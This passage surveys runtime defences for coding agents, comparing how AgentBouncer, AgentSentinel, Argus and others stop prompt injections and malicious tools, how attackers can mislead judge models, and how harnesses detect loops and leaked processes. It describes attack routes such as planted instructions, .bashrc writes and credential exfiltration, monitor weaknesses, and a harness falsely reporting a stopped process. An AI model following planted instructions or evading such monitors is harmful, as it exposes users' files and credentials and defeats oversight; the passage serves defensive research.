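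For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent without supervision and with five other defences. AgentSpec's fixed rules check the text of tool calls. The researchers tested Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, in two ways, once checking only the initial prompt and once checking every tool call. Drift has one model write a plan and another check whether tool calls fit it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed the fifth defence, AgentSentinel, to monitor system events and have a language model audit the sensitive ones.

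In the table, an attack succeeds if its harmful effect occurs. The last two columns come from 85 tasks without an attack, and the last row is AgentBouncer with the judge removed.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | – |
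| Llama Guard on tool calls | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without the judge | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

AgentBouncer let 36 of the 340 attacks through. With it, the agent solved about one more task out of 85 than it did unsupervised, which shows only that AgentBouncer did no visible damage to the agent's work. AgentSentinel and Llama Guard on the prompt scored higher by only two or three tasks, which could also be chance.

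Llama Guard stopped almost as many attacks when it checked every tool call, but it refused so much that the agent solved just one task. Drift interfered little and stopped about two thirds of the prompt injections, but it stopped none of the attacks by the other three routes. When the task description presented a planted script as required, Drift made running it part of the plan.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to AgentSpec and Drift, because Joos and Pradel had to adapt both to an agent that does everything through a shell. But AgentSpec's rules were written with the same collection of risky code in mind, and it still missed 89% of the malicious tools.

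A second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did better in both roles. With it, 7.65% of attacks succeeded and the agent solved 87.06% of the tasks. The method therefore doesn't depend on one company's model, although the test covers only one agent.

### Refusing before and killing after

AgentSentinel and AgentBouncer both use a language model to judge what programs do to the system. Hu and colleagues say that AgentSentinel halts a sensitive operation until the audit is complete, but in Joos and Pradel's test it often acted too late. It killed the process after the full harmful effect had occurred in 24 attacks, and after part of it had occurred in another 37. In one of the 24, a malicious tool checked a code change and secretly deleted a system file. AgentSentinel's auditor classified the deletion as harmful, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished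 its task.

A likely explanation is that the process stops only after the system call has finished, which also makes tracepoints a poor defence for irreplaceable files. Hu and colleagues' formal description allows for partial effects before a process ends.

Timing explains only part of the difference between the two systems. AgentSentinel failed to stop 115 attacks, so even if it had prevented the 24 late ones, about 27% of attacks would still have succeeded. It also had less information. Its auditor couldn't read the address or content of web requests, and it judged the attacker's connection safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. The auditor received no event when an attack killed an unrelated background process, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded.

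Refusing a single system call is also less disruptive than killing a process. AgentBouncer wrongly refused a system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, slightly more than AgentSentinel's error rate of 2.48%. But all of AgentSentinel's mistakes made the tool call fail, compared with only about one in thirteen of AgentBouncer's.

During the attack runs, most of AgentBouncer's mistaken refusals concerned `/etc/passwd`, a file that `ls` reads to turn account numbers into names. The judge's instructions list the file as sensitive. When `ls` can't open it, `ls` prints the numbers instead, and the agent continues working.

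AgentSentinel was slower too, making about 64 model calls per task and more than quadrupling the task time. To stop audits from exceeding a tool's time limit, Hu and colleagues limited auditing to 110 seconds per process in their tests. After that, AgentSentinel only logs what the process does. They acknowledge that a tool call with many sensitive operations could therefore get harmful ones past the auditor.

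AgentSentinel's evaluation supports the basic idea of judging system events. On 60 attack scenarios, with older models, AgentSentinel stopped the harmful operations without preventing the legitimate task in 79.6% of cases on average. When the researchers removed the system events and left the auditor with only the task and tool calls, the figure fell to 29.2%.

### Does AgentBouncer need the judge?

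Without its judge, AgentBouncer refuses everything the profile doesn't cover. No attack succeeded in this configuration, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. It couldn't save any changes to the project's files. In the few tasks it solved, the agent submitted a correct change without first writing it to the repository.

Joos and Pradel take this as evidence that a fixed list can't serve open-ended tasks. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would give a programming agent a policy that forbids editing the project. They didn't test a fixed policy that also allows such edits, as the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex do. With that policy, the agent would presumably have solved far more tasks, and the policy might still have stopped many of the attacks on system files and credentials.

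The judge would still be needed where the task determines whether to allow access outside the project, as with the line in `.bashrc`. How often this happens will vary a lot. It may be rare for an agent that fixes bugs in a prepared container, and Joos and Pradel say that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern.

### What still got through

AgentBouncer stopped every attempt by every route in 11 of the 17 attack categories. The judge was reliable when the harm was visible in the request itself. For example, it blocked a script's attempt to overwrite cloud credentials, even though the task description called the script a mandatory check.

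Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Whether these should count as attacks is debatable, but the benchmark counts them because a real attacker could use them as part of something worse.

More worryingly, 5 of 20 attempts to write malicious code to `.bashrc` succeeded. The judge is told that a program is trying to write to the file, but isn't given the content. Joos and Pradel suggest including it. For the same reason, the judge could miss harmful code that runs only after the agent has finished, such as code in a project's automated tests.

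The caches caused 2 of the 36 failures. In one, the judge had approved a harmless request to read a processor setting and extended its approval to an entire system folder. A later request from the malicious tool fell within that folder, so AgentBouncer did not send it to the judge. The request exposed only trivial information, but an overly broad approval could do more harm elsewhere.

### Argus

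*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, also from November 2026, presents Argus, a system that starts from the user's request. Argus copies the messages the agent sends to its model just before they are encrypted, and finds the user's words in them. It accepts text as the user's only if the same text arrived through a channel such as the command line or the keyboard. It therefore doesn't treat text from a web page as the user's, even if the page claims to speak for the user.

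A language model turns the request into a list of files and network hosts, with the rights the user has granted on each. The model reads only the request, and Argus discards any file or host that the request doesn't name word for word. If the user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, the agent gets the right to read that file but not to delete it. The agent can also work in its project folder and contact approved services such as Python's package registry.

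Argus lets most operations proceed and checks them afterwards. It holds those that could do damage beyond the task:

- sending data over the network
- changing files outside the project
- deleting or replacing files that existed before the session
- sending signals to processes that the agent didn't start

An eBPF program can't wait for an answer, so Argus has the kernel abort the call and freeze the process. A separate program compares the operation with the user's request. If names and locations aren't enough to decide, it asks a second language model, which can approve the operation only with a confidence of at least 0.7. Argus then wakes the process, and the kernel tries the call again. If no approval arrives in time, Argus kills the process.

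Argus kills only the offending process and its children. The agent sees that its command failed and can try another approach. After ten interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a planted instruction makes it try to send a cloud credential to an outside server. Argus lets the agent edit the project, install a package and read the credential, but it labels every process that the credential might have reached, as ActPlane would. When a labeled process tries to connect to the outside server, Argus pauses the connection, finds no support for it in the user's request and kills the process. The credential stays on the machine, and the agent can go back to fixing the test.

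#### Measuring Argus

The researchers built their own benchmark, ORBIT, with 126 attack runs and 43 benign runs. Most of the attacks plant instructions in material that the agent reads, such as web pages, local files and search results. They tested four models as agents and used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini as the auditing model throughout. Their measures are:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of attack runs in which the planted instruction had its intended effect. The benchmark looks for a trace of the effect, such as a particular file, and doesn't rely on Argus's own alerts.
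- **Defence success rate:** 100% minus the attack success rate. It counts every attack that failed, including those that the agent's model refused without any help from Argus.
- **False positive rate:** the share of benign runs in which Argus raised an alert or ended the session.
- **Utility:** the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task.

The researchers repeated each attack run five times and counted it as a success for the attacker if any of the five worked.

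| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

These attack figures exclude 15 runs in which the attacker tries to switch Argus off. None of these attempts succeeded. The published overall results also exclude these runs, except for GPT-5.1 with Argus, where including them lowers attack success to 38.9%. When every model is scored on the same 111 runs, the average defence success rate is 72.8%, compared with the published 74.1%.

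The averages combine very different results for different types of attack. Argus did well when an attack involved an unusual connection or program. It did much worse against instructions hidden in web pages, files and search results. For every model except Opus 4.7, between 53% and 80% of these attacks still succeeded. Such attacks use the same file reads and web requests as ordinary work. Argus also lets file reads proceed before checking them, which may explain some of the failures.

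Some of the perfect scores are due to the agent's model rather than Argus. Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused every attack in three of the nine groups before Argus was installed, so Argus could not improve those scores. GPT-5.1 is a better test because it followed nearly every planted instruction without Argus. Argus cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.1 by more than half.

With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped only 1 of 15 attacks contained in the user's own request. This is unsurprising because Argus treats that request as its source of authority. The researchers exclude such attacks from Argus's guarantees.

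False alarms were a serious problem only with GLM-5.2, for which Argus raised them in 12 of the 43 benign runs. Utility still fell by just 0.7 percentage points on average across the four models, because an agent that loses one process can usually find another way to do its task.

On GPT-5.1, Argus also did somewhat better than CaMeL, which restricts an agent's tool calls before they run. Over all 126 attack runs, the defence success rate was 61.1% for Argus and 54.8% for CaMeL. The difference in utility was larger, with 98.2% for Argus and 77.0% for CaMeL.

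### Why the two sets of figures don't compare

AgentBouncer's 10.59% and Argus's 44.1% are not directly comparable, although both teams used the same agent software, mini-swe-agent. Joos and Pradel counted single runs, whereas an attacker in ORBIT had five chances. An attack that works one time in ten would succeed at least once in about 41% of sets of five tries.

The attacks differ too. Half of Joos and Pradel's attacks came from malicious tools and poisoned repositories, where ordinary work triggers the harmful code. Most of ORBIT's attacks depend on the model following a planted instruction, which Opus 4.7 rarely did. Most of them therefore fail against Opus 4.7 even without a defence, whereas the agent used to test AgentBouncer carried out nearly all of the attacks when it had no defence.

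The false positive rates also can't be compared directly, because AgentBouncer's 3.42% is a share of tool calls, while Argus's 27.9% with GLM-5.2 is a share of whole runs, each of which can contain dozens of calls. Only a test of both systems on the same attacks, with the same models, could show which is better, and neither team ran one.

### Can an attacker mislead the judge?

One objection is that the judge has the same weakness as the agent it supervises. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and a better prompt can't fix this. A planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

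Designers respond mainly by limiting what the judge reads. Claude Code's automatic approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations of its reasons. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the approver to make a bad decision. Adding the explanations and tool results back made the approver worse at catching overeager actions.

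AgentBouncer also withholds tool output but shows its judge the agent's stated reason, which Joos and Pradel consider important for understanding the call. An honest explanation helps the judge recognise unusual but legitimate work, while a hijacked agent's explanation argues for what the attacker wants. Anthropic's choice to withhold the reason looks safer, although neither team has tested both designs on the same attacks.

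Argus's auditing model has to read file names and command arguments, which an attacker may have written. Argus cuts each of these to 512 bytes and tells the model to treat any instruction inside them as a sign of an attack.

The evidence suggests these measures help but don't solve the problem. AgentBouncer's judge reads the user's task, and attacks that put text in the task succeeded twice as often as the others (14.12% against 7.06%). Most of the successful ones weren't clearly harmful, so the higher rate may reflect the judge resolving unclear cases in the user's favor more than attackers controlling its decisions.

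Hu and colleagues attacked AgentSentinel's own components in 20 tests and succeeded in three. In one, planted text misled the auditor, and in another it misled the model that summarises the task. In the third, a poor summary led the auditor to apply permissions from an earlier task. All three successful attacks involved older GPT models, and no attack succeeded against the two Claude models.

ORBIT includes six attacks designed around Argus's rules for approving connections. With Argus running, three of them succeeded against each of GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2. That is the same number as without Argus for GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and one more for Sonnet 4.6. Six attacks are too few to measure much, but they are closer to what a determined attacker would do than a fixed list of planted instructions is.

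Defenders can adapt as well. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions to find ones that Anthropic's approver missed. After Anthropic gave the approver more context, such as whether a repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement also held for attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The attacks were built to find weaknesses, so the 7% miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

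A language model also can't meet Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be small enough to verify, so Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantee and recommend using AgentBouncer alongside controls that give the agent as little access as possible. A developer who knows that no task will ever need a certain file should deny access to it in the profile. AgentBouncer then never sends requests for that file to the judge, so an attacker can't gain access to it by manipulating the judge's decision.

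## Detecting loops

AgentBouncer's judge evaluates one request at a time. If an agent runs the same failing test two hundred times, the harm comes from the number of runs, and no single run is a reason for the judge to refuse. The cache also approves most of the repeats without sending them to the judge.

A resource loop is repetition that keeps using computing time, memory or money with no progress and no effective limit. A long task can look similar from outside. Renaming a function in 400 files takes hundreds of nearly identical tool calls, but each one advances the task by changing a different file. A useful retry also repeats an action, but with some reason to expect a different result, such as a code edit since the last test or a network dropout that made a download fail.

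Polling is harder to classify. An agent that checks every 30 seconds whether a build has finished may get the same answer forty times before the build finishes. If the build has crashed and the answer will never change, the same polling is a loop unless a time limit ends it.

Sometimes nobody can tell until afterwards whether a loop made progress. A test that fails at random may pass on its fifth identical run, in which case the first four weren't wasted. A web server is designed to wait for requests in an endless loop, so whether it is wasting resources depends on whether anyone still needs it.

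### Where loops occur

If an agent runs a script that loops forever, the harness waits for a single tool call that never returns. A detector that works by comparing tool calls cannot detect this loop, because the whole loop happens within one call.

In a loop of model and tool calls, each program finishes normally, but the agent keeps starting new ones. The model may make the same call repeatedly. The harness's code can also cause the repetition, for example by sending the model's answer back for correction whenever parsing fails.

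Loops between agents arise when each agent's output becomes the other's next task. For example, a reviewer agent rejects a change, a programmer agent resubmits it, and the reviewer rejects it again. Two agents that reply to every message can keep going indefinitely, and one such exchange lasted nine days. These loops are hard to spot in one agent's records because each message may be worded differently.

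### Why no test works for every program

Ideally, the harness would check a program before running it and refuse any program that never stops. It follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no such check can be right about every program. Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(program, input)` that always gave the correct answer. Then anyone could write this:

```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
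        while True: pass      # run forever
    else:
        return                # stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it runs forever if `halts` returns true and stops if `halts` returns false. Both answers are wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

It is still possible to determine whether some programs will finish. The kernel's check on eBPF programs rejects any program it can't prove will finish, so it also rejects some that would have. A programming agent couldn't work under such a strict rule. Its next step also depends on the model's output and on whatever it reads, neither of which is in any source code.

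A monitor avoids prediction by watching the run and stopping it when it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. It has only the steps taken so far to go on, so every forbidden run must reach a point after which no continuation could make it acceptable. If P is the set of permitted runs, σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first i steps, the condition is:

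σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

A monitor can enforce "stop within 200 steps" because a run breaks the rule at step 201, and nothing it does later can change that. It can't enforce "finish eventually" because no step breaks that rule. A program that has taken a million steps might still finish on the next one. Computer scientists call the first kind of rule a safety property and the second a liveness property.

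Harnesses therefore stop a run when it reaches a fixed limit. Any limit will sometimes stop a run too early. For example, a limit of 200 steps stops a run that would have succeeded at step 201. A limit also guarantees only that the run ends, not that the agent completes the task.

### Limits on turns, time and money

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark of engineering calculations, limited each run of the coding agent OpenHands to 2,000,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), 200 iterations and two hours.

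The three limits catch different problems. A time limit stops a command that never returns, but an iteration limit doesn't. A fast loop can still spend a lot of money before a two-hour limit stops it. The number of calls is a poor guide to their cost. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that a model kept repeating a successful tool call, in some cases for 37 hours. The user's app made 83 calls to the model in one day, and the bill was more than £400. Nobody has verified the report, but if it is accurate, a limit of 100 calls a day wouldn't have helped.

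*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses, which differ a lot in the limits they set. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest, limits steps, cost and time, and stops after a set number of malformed replies in a row. Mistral Vibe can check the number of turns, cost and tokens before each turn. Hermes allows 90 iterations for each user request, then makes one last model call to summarise the work so the user knows what is unfinished. OpenCode has no step limit unless the user sets one, and Pi's developers deliberately left one out.

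Separate limits for each agent can still allow too many turns in total. If an agent can take 50 turns and start a helper on each one, and each helper can also take 50 turns, the helpers can take 2,500 turns without any agent exceeding its limit. A single limit shared by the agent and all its helpers would prevent this. A conversation between two agents also needs a shared limit, since neither agent might ever exceed its own.

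### How OpenHands and Gemini CLI detect loops

An agent that gets stuck on turn 20 can waste 180 turns before it reaches a 200-turn limit. Loop detectors try to stop it sooner by comparing its recent actions.

OpenHands has one switched on by default. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* documents five patterns, which it looks for in the events since the user's last message:

| Pattern | Threshold |
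|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without any user input or progress | 3 messages in a row |
| Two different action-and-result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The conversation repeatedly exceeds the model's input limit | No number given |

OpenHands counts two actions as the same if they have the same tool, content and stated thought from the model. It counts two results as the same if they have the same tool and content. It ignores the identifiers and timestamps attached to these events.

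Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses a simpler rule for tool calls. It combines the tool's name and arguments into a short code, called a hash, and counts how many times in a row the same code appears. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the threshold is five:

```
key = hash(tool name, arguments)
if key == previous_key:   count = count + 1
else:                     count = 1
previous_key = key
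if count == 5:            report a loop
```

A second check detects when a model writes the same text over and over. Gemini CLI cuts the text into overlapping chunks of fixed size and records where each chunk appears, according to comments in its code (Google, 2025). It reports a loop when the same chunk has appeared enough times (ten, according to Barbaste and colleagues) and the copies are on average at most five chunk lengths apart. The distance limit keeps a phrase scattered through a long answer from counting as a loop. Gemini CLI also turns this check off inside blocks of code, where repetition is normal.

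#### A failing test

In this example, an agent has to fix shopping cart code that adds up prices incorrectly. It first edits the code between test runs, then stops editing and only reruns the test. The wording of each result and of the agent's thoughts stays the same unless the table shows a difference.

| Step | Action | Result | Identical steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test | Fails: total is 0, expected 30 | 1 |
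| 2 | Edit `cart.py` | Saved | 1 |
| 3 | Run the test | Fails: total is 20, expected 30 | 1 |
| 4 | Edit `cart.py` | Saved | 1 |
| 5 | Run the test | Fails: total is 20, expected 30 | 1 |
| 6 | Run the test | The same | 2 |
| 7 | Run the test | The same | 3 |
| 8 | Run the test | The same | 4 |
| 9 | Run the test | The same | 5 |

The agent runs the same command three times in the first five steps, but neither detector would report a loop there because each edit resets the count. OpenHands would report one at step 8, or at step 7 if it treats a failing test as an error, which its documentation leaves unclear. Gemini CLI would report one at step 9.

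Small changes to the example can affect whether an agent detects the loop. Many test programs print how long they took, so the result might end with "0.12s" once and "0.13s" the next time. Gemini CLI would still detect the loop because it ignores results. OpenHands compares the text of the results, so the changing time would presumably hide the repetition, as would a new explanation from the model before each run.

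OpenHands' rule works better than Gemini CLI's, however, when an agent is polling. If an agent checks on a build five times and reads "20% done", "40% done" and so on, Gemini CLI's rule reports a loop because the calls are identical, while OpenHands' rule doesn't because the results differ.

OpenClaw, an assistant that can use many tools, has separate detectors for repeated calls, polling without progress, and alternation between two calls. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, it keeps the last 30 calls, warns after 10 repeats and blocks after 20 if the results are also identical. It compares commands by their exit code and output, ignoring the duration and process number that the harness records. A time printed in the output would still make two results differ.

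All three systems can miss a three-step loop, such as reading a file, searching for a word and running a test, because no call repeats immediately and the pattern isn't an alternation between two calls. An exact comparison also treats `pytest` and `pytest -v` as different actions, although the second runs the same tests and only makes the output more detailed.

#### Asking a model about progress

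Gemini CLI's third check asks a language model whether the agent is stuck. This could catch longer cycles and loops whose repetitions differ trivially, but it costs money and can be wrong. Since March 2026, the check first runs after 40 turns on the same request, and then every 10 turns by default.

*TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a system for controlling the cost of coding agents. The system uses a model only after a fixed rule has flagged a possible loop. The model receives a digest with counters and the last 24 actions, including commands, names of edited files and types of error. It is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a test that now fails in a different way. In the shopping cart example, the change in the total from 0 to 20 would count as progress.

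### What to do about a detected loop

Some harnesses only warn the model. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row. Hermes warns after two identical failures, and its option to stop the agent after eight is off by default. OpenCode instead asks the user for approval after three identical calls. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) also asks, and each approval covers only one more repetition. Its developers added the detector after agents kept trying to read files that didn't exist. Their existing iteration limits were too coarse to catch this.

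Barbaste and colleagues write that Gemini CLI aborts a loop when it detects one. But the developer of Koda, a coding agent with a detector modelled on Gemini CLI's, writes that Gemini CLI first tells the model to take a step back and stops only on the second detection.

OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, the documentation of a commercial tool, warns that a model can keep retrying a blocked call forever unless another rule stops the run. OpenRouter also lets developers hand the next turn to a stronger model. This makes sense if the stronger model might find an approach the weaker one missed, but each turn then costs more, so these handoffs need a limit too.

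There is little evidence of how much any of these responses helps. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* kept its detector on in every experiment, so its results don't isolate the detector's effect. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a detector that prompts the model to try something else when a repeated command fails in the same way. The test combined it with two other changes to the harness, so any improvement could have come from those.

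Barbaste and colleagues found no loop detector in Codex or in a March 2026 version of Claude Code. Koda's developer takes this as a sign that the companies behind them trust their models. OpenClaw's documentation says that the strongest models rarely need its main detector, which is off by default. A narrower guard stays on for one situation in which even a capable model can get stuck. When a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and the model may then repeat something it no longer has a record of trying. OpenClaw ends the run if the agent makes the same call and gets the same result three times just after a summary.

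### False alarms

*AgentCgroup* reports that the agent repeated the same test command three or more times in 85% to 97% of the coding tasks measured. Most of these repeats were presumably ordinary debugging. A detector that counted test runs across a whole session and stopped the agent at the third would interrupt nearly every task.

Requiring the repeats to be consecutive removes many of these false alarms, because a programmer agent usually edits something between tests. It doesn't remove them all, since an agent may reasonably run an unreliable test ten times in a row to find out how often it fails.

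Language models that check for loops produce a different kind of false alarm. SandyTao520 (2026), a Gemini CLI contributor, reported in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* that the model flagged legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. The model received only the recent turns, so its input didn't show that the user had asked for the same change everywhere. Its instructions were also vague and didn't include checking whether the calls concerned different files.

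SandyTao520 gave the model that checks for loops the user's request, rewrote its instructions and moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40. The change included software tests, but no one measured how often false alarms occurred before or after it. An automated reviewer pointed out that text in the request could now manipulate the model. The risk seems acceptable because a successful manipulation would mostly hide a loop that a turn or cost limit would end later.

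TokenEconomizer, by contrast, withholds the text of the task from its judge. The judge may therefore have more trouble with batch work, although the names of the edited files give it some of the same information.

### Finding missing limits in source code

A detector that watches an agent can't act until the agent has started to loop, but developers can also look for missing limits before anyone runs the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAL-Scan, a tool that searches the source code of Python agent projects for paths that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. A path counts even if the repetition hasn't happened yet or would be useful.

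One case comes from an NVIDIA example of a customer service assistant. Simplified, the code works like this:

```
while True:
    answer = model(messages)
    if answer is empty:
        messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
    else:
        return answer
```

If the model keeps returning empty answers, the program keeps calling it, and each call costs more because the list of messages has grown. IAL-Scan analyses such code in several steps:

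1. It extracts the relevant facts. Here these are a loop, a costly model call, a growing list and an exit.
2. It connects them in a graph, with arrows from each step to the steps that can follow. Libraries for building agents often hide some of these connections, because a developer registers a tool in one place and the library calls it from another. IAL-Scan includes models of eight such libraries to fill in the missing arrows.
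3. It searches the graph for groups of steps that can all reach one another, which means that execution can go round in a circle. In the example, the circle leads from the model call to the longer list and back.
4. It determines what controls the repetition and whether a limit covers it. The exit in the example doesn't count as a limit, because it depends on the model's answer. Replacing `while True` with a maximum of five attempts would count.
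5. A language model reviews the doubtful cases and can only remove them from the list.

The fourth step must check which loop a limit applies to, so searching for the word "limit" isn't enough. If an evaluator keeps restarting an agent until it accepts the result, a cap on the agent's turns doesn't limit the number of restarts, so IAL-Scan would still report the outer loop.

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 public repositories. It found 340 possible problems in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed the reports and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Of the confirmed problems, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between several agents. In the six false reports, a limit existed but was hard to find, for instance because it was a library's default setting.

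A confirmation means that the reviewers found a path with no strong limit by reading the code, not that the project has ever looped in use. Some of these paths may need an unlikely series of bad model outputs to loop, although an attacker who can influence the model's input might be able to cause one.

The 47 projects are less than 1% of the repositories, but this is a poor estimate of how common the problem is. When Hou and colleagues reviewed extra alerts from two other methods, they found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They looked only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found something to examine, so they don't know how many it missed elsewhere. The language model's review also varies between runs. Three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, while the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini kept only 41.

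IAL-Scan deliberately excludes some problems, including floods of network traffic, prompts designed to make a model do excessive work, and tampering with the libraries. The most important exclusion is repetition that can be recognized as useless only by understanding its meaning. For example, a research agent limited to 200 searches might use 190 of them to reword the same question. IAL-Scan would report nothing because the code has a limit, and a detector that compares calls would miss the repetition because each search has different text.

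### What the system-call record adds

The kernel's record can fill some gaps in the harness's record. In the shopping cart example, the agent might change `cart.py` through a script instead of the editing tool. A detector that reads only tool calls might miss this edit, but the kernel receives the request to write to the file. A harness could use the kernel's record to reset its count only when a relevant file has changed since the last test.

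Test programs write temporary files and reports on every run, so a rule that treated any write as progress would never detect a loop that runs tests. A code formatter may rewrite a file without changing its contents. Comparing hashes of the source files before and after each run would handle both cases better than counting writes.

System calls can also reveal loops inside one program. A script that tries to reach a dead server repeatedly makes the same connection request, and the kernel receives every attempt even though the harness is waiting for a single tool call. But a program that only calculates may make no system calls for hours, so an empty record could mean a useful simulation or an endless loop. Processor time distinguishes a busy program from one that is waiting, but doesn't show whether the calculation will ever finish.

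The record is least useful for loops between agents. If the agents run on different machines, each kernel handles only encrypted messages to and from a server, and these look the same whether the agents are making progress or thanking each other. AgentSight captures the text exchanged with the model alongside kernel events, which makes it possible to judge what the messages mean. Neither record contains the price of a model call, so the harness or the company that sells access to the model has to enforce any spending limit.

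## Leaked processes and limits on resources

A turn limit ends an agent's loop, but programs the agent started may keep running. A leaked process is one that unintentionally keeps running after the task that started it has ended. For example, an agent might start a test program that hangs, give up on it and finish the task another way. The test program keeps using memory, and perhaps processor time, until somebody notices.

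### What counts as a leak

Whether a process is a leak depends on whether the user wants it to keep running. A programmer who asks an agent to start a web server probably wants to use it after the agent finishes. Claude Code also has background sessions, which Anthropic's *Agent view* describes as full conversations that keep running with no terminal attached. The kernel has no record of what the user wanted, so the harness has to keep a list of the background processes that somebody asked for.

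A finished process can look like a leak too. When a process exits, the kernel keeps a short record of it until its parent collects the exit status. A process in this state, called a zombie, runs no code and holds almost no memory. According to *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the Linux documentation on grouping processes, the kernel treats a group containing only zombies as empty.

A memory leak occurs when a single process keeps memory it no longer needs. Leaked processes can look like a memory leak because each one takes up memory. In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, a user of the coding editor Cursor suspected a memory leak, but the test processes had kept running after their tests finished. Someone replied on Cursor's forum that this was a known issue with the agent's background processes and suggested quitting them by hand. Quitting them frees the memory at once, whereas a memory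 leak comes back until someone fixes the program.

### How a process outlives its command

Suppose an agent runs `npm test`. The shell starts `npm`, which starts a test runner, which starts four workers. One worker hangs and the harness's time limit runs out. If the harness kills only the shell, the other processes can keep running, because Linux doesn't normally end a process when its parent ends. The kernel gives the orphaned process a new parent, usually init, the first process on the machine. Init collects the exit status when the orphan finishes but doesn't stop it.

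*Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* reports that an agent started several test runs because earlier ones hung. The runs were still using a lot of processor time under init after the user closed the editor.

A long-standing partial remedy on Unix is to put a command and its children in one process group and signal the whole group to stop. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* does this, then waits five seconds and kills any processes that remain.

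A process can leave its process group by starting its own session, and background programs often do this for good reasons. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case from scientific computing in which the stop signal reached the agent but not the simulation it had launched, because the simulation's process manager ran in a separate session. The supervisor now signals the whole process tree, but this can still miss processes. When a process in the middle of the tree exits, init becomes the parent of its children, and they no longer appear under the agent.

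Some harnesses report that they have stopped a process when they haven't. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested how three coding agents stop a background task, with five runs each:

- Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under init.
- Codex stopped the task by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session.
- Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its identifiers referred to a wrapper shell instead of the process itself.

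Five runs of one version can't show that the failure always happens. But when it does, the model receives a false report and has no reason to look for the process.

Other harnesses are designed to keep processes alive. *Sema Code* (2026) describes one that moves a command to the background when it times out, then notifies the agent when the command finishes. This is useful for a slow compilation, but a command that never finishes will stay in the background until the agent or a person stops it.

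An agent can also search for leftover processes by name, but this is risky. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports two trials in which an agent killed its own session. The agent's command line contained the full task prompt, which included a script's name, so a search for that name also matched the agent.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing the stop function at every phase of a run, including while a tool is running or an approval request is open, and checking each time that no child process is still running. It also says that a stop function can't help if something kills the harness just after it starts, before it is ready to handle signals. In that case, the harness's command keeps running.

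### Four attempts to cause a loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how an ordinary request can leave processes behind. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had email, chat and shell access. One case study began when an owner shut down an agent called Flux to end a seemingly endless conversation, then learned that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

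The researchers then tried to cause a real loop, using Flux and another agent, Ash. Both ran on OpenClaw with the model Kimi K2.5. The requests came from someone who didn't own the agents.

1. The researcher asked Ash to check its files for recent changes and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes with growing gaps between checks, and stopped.
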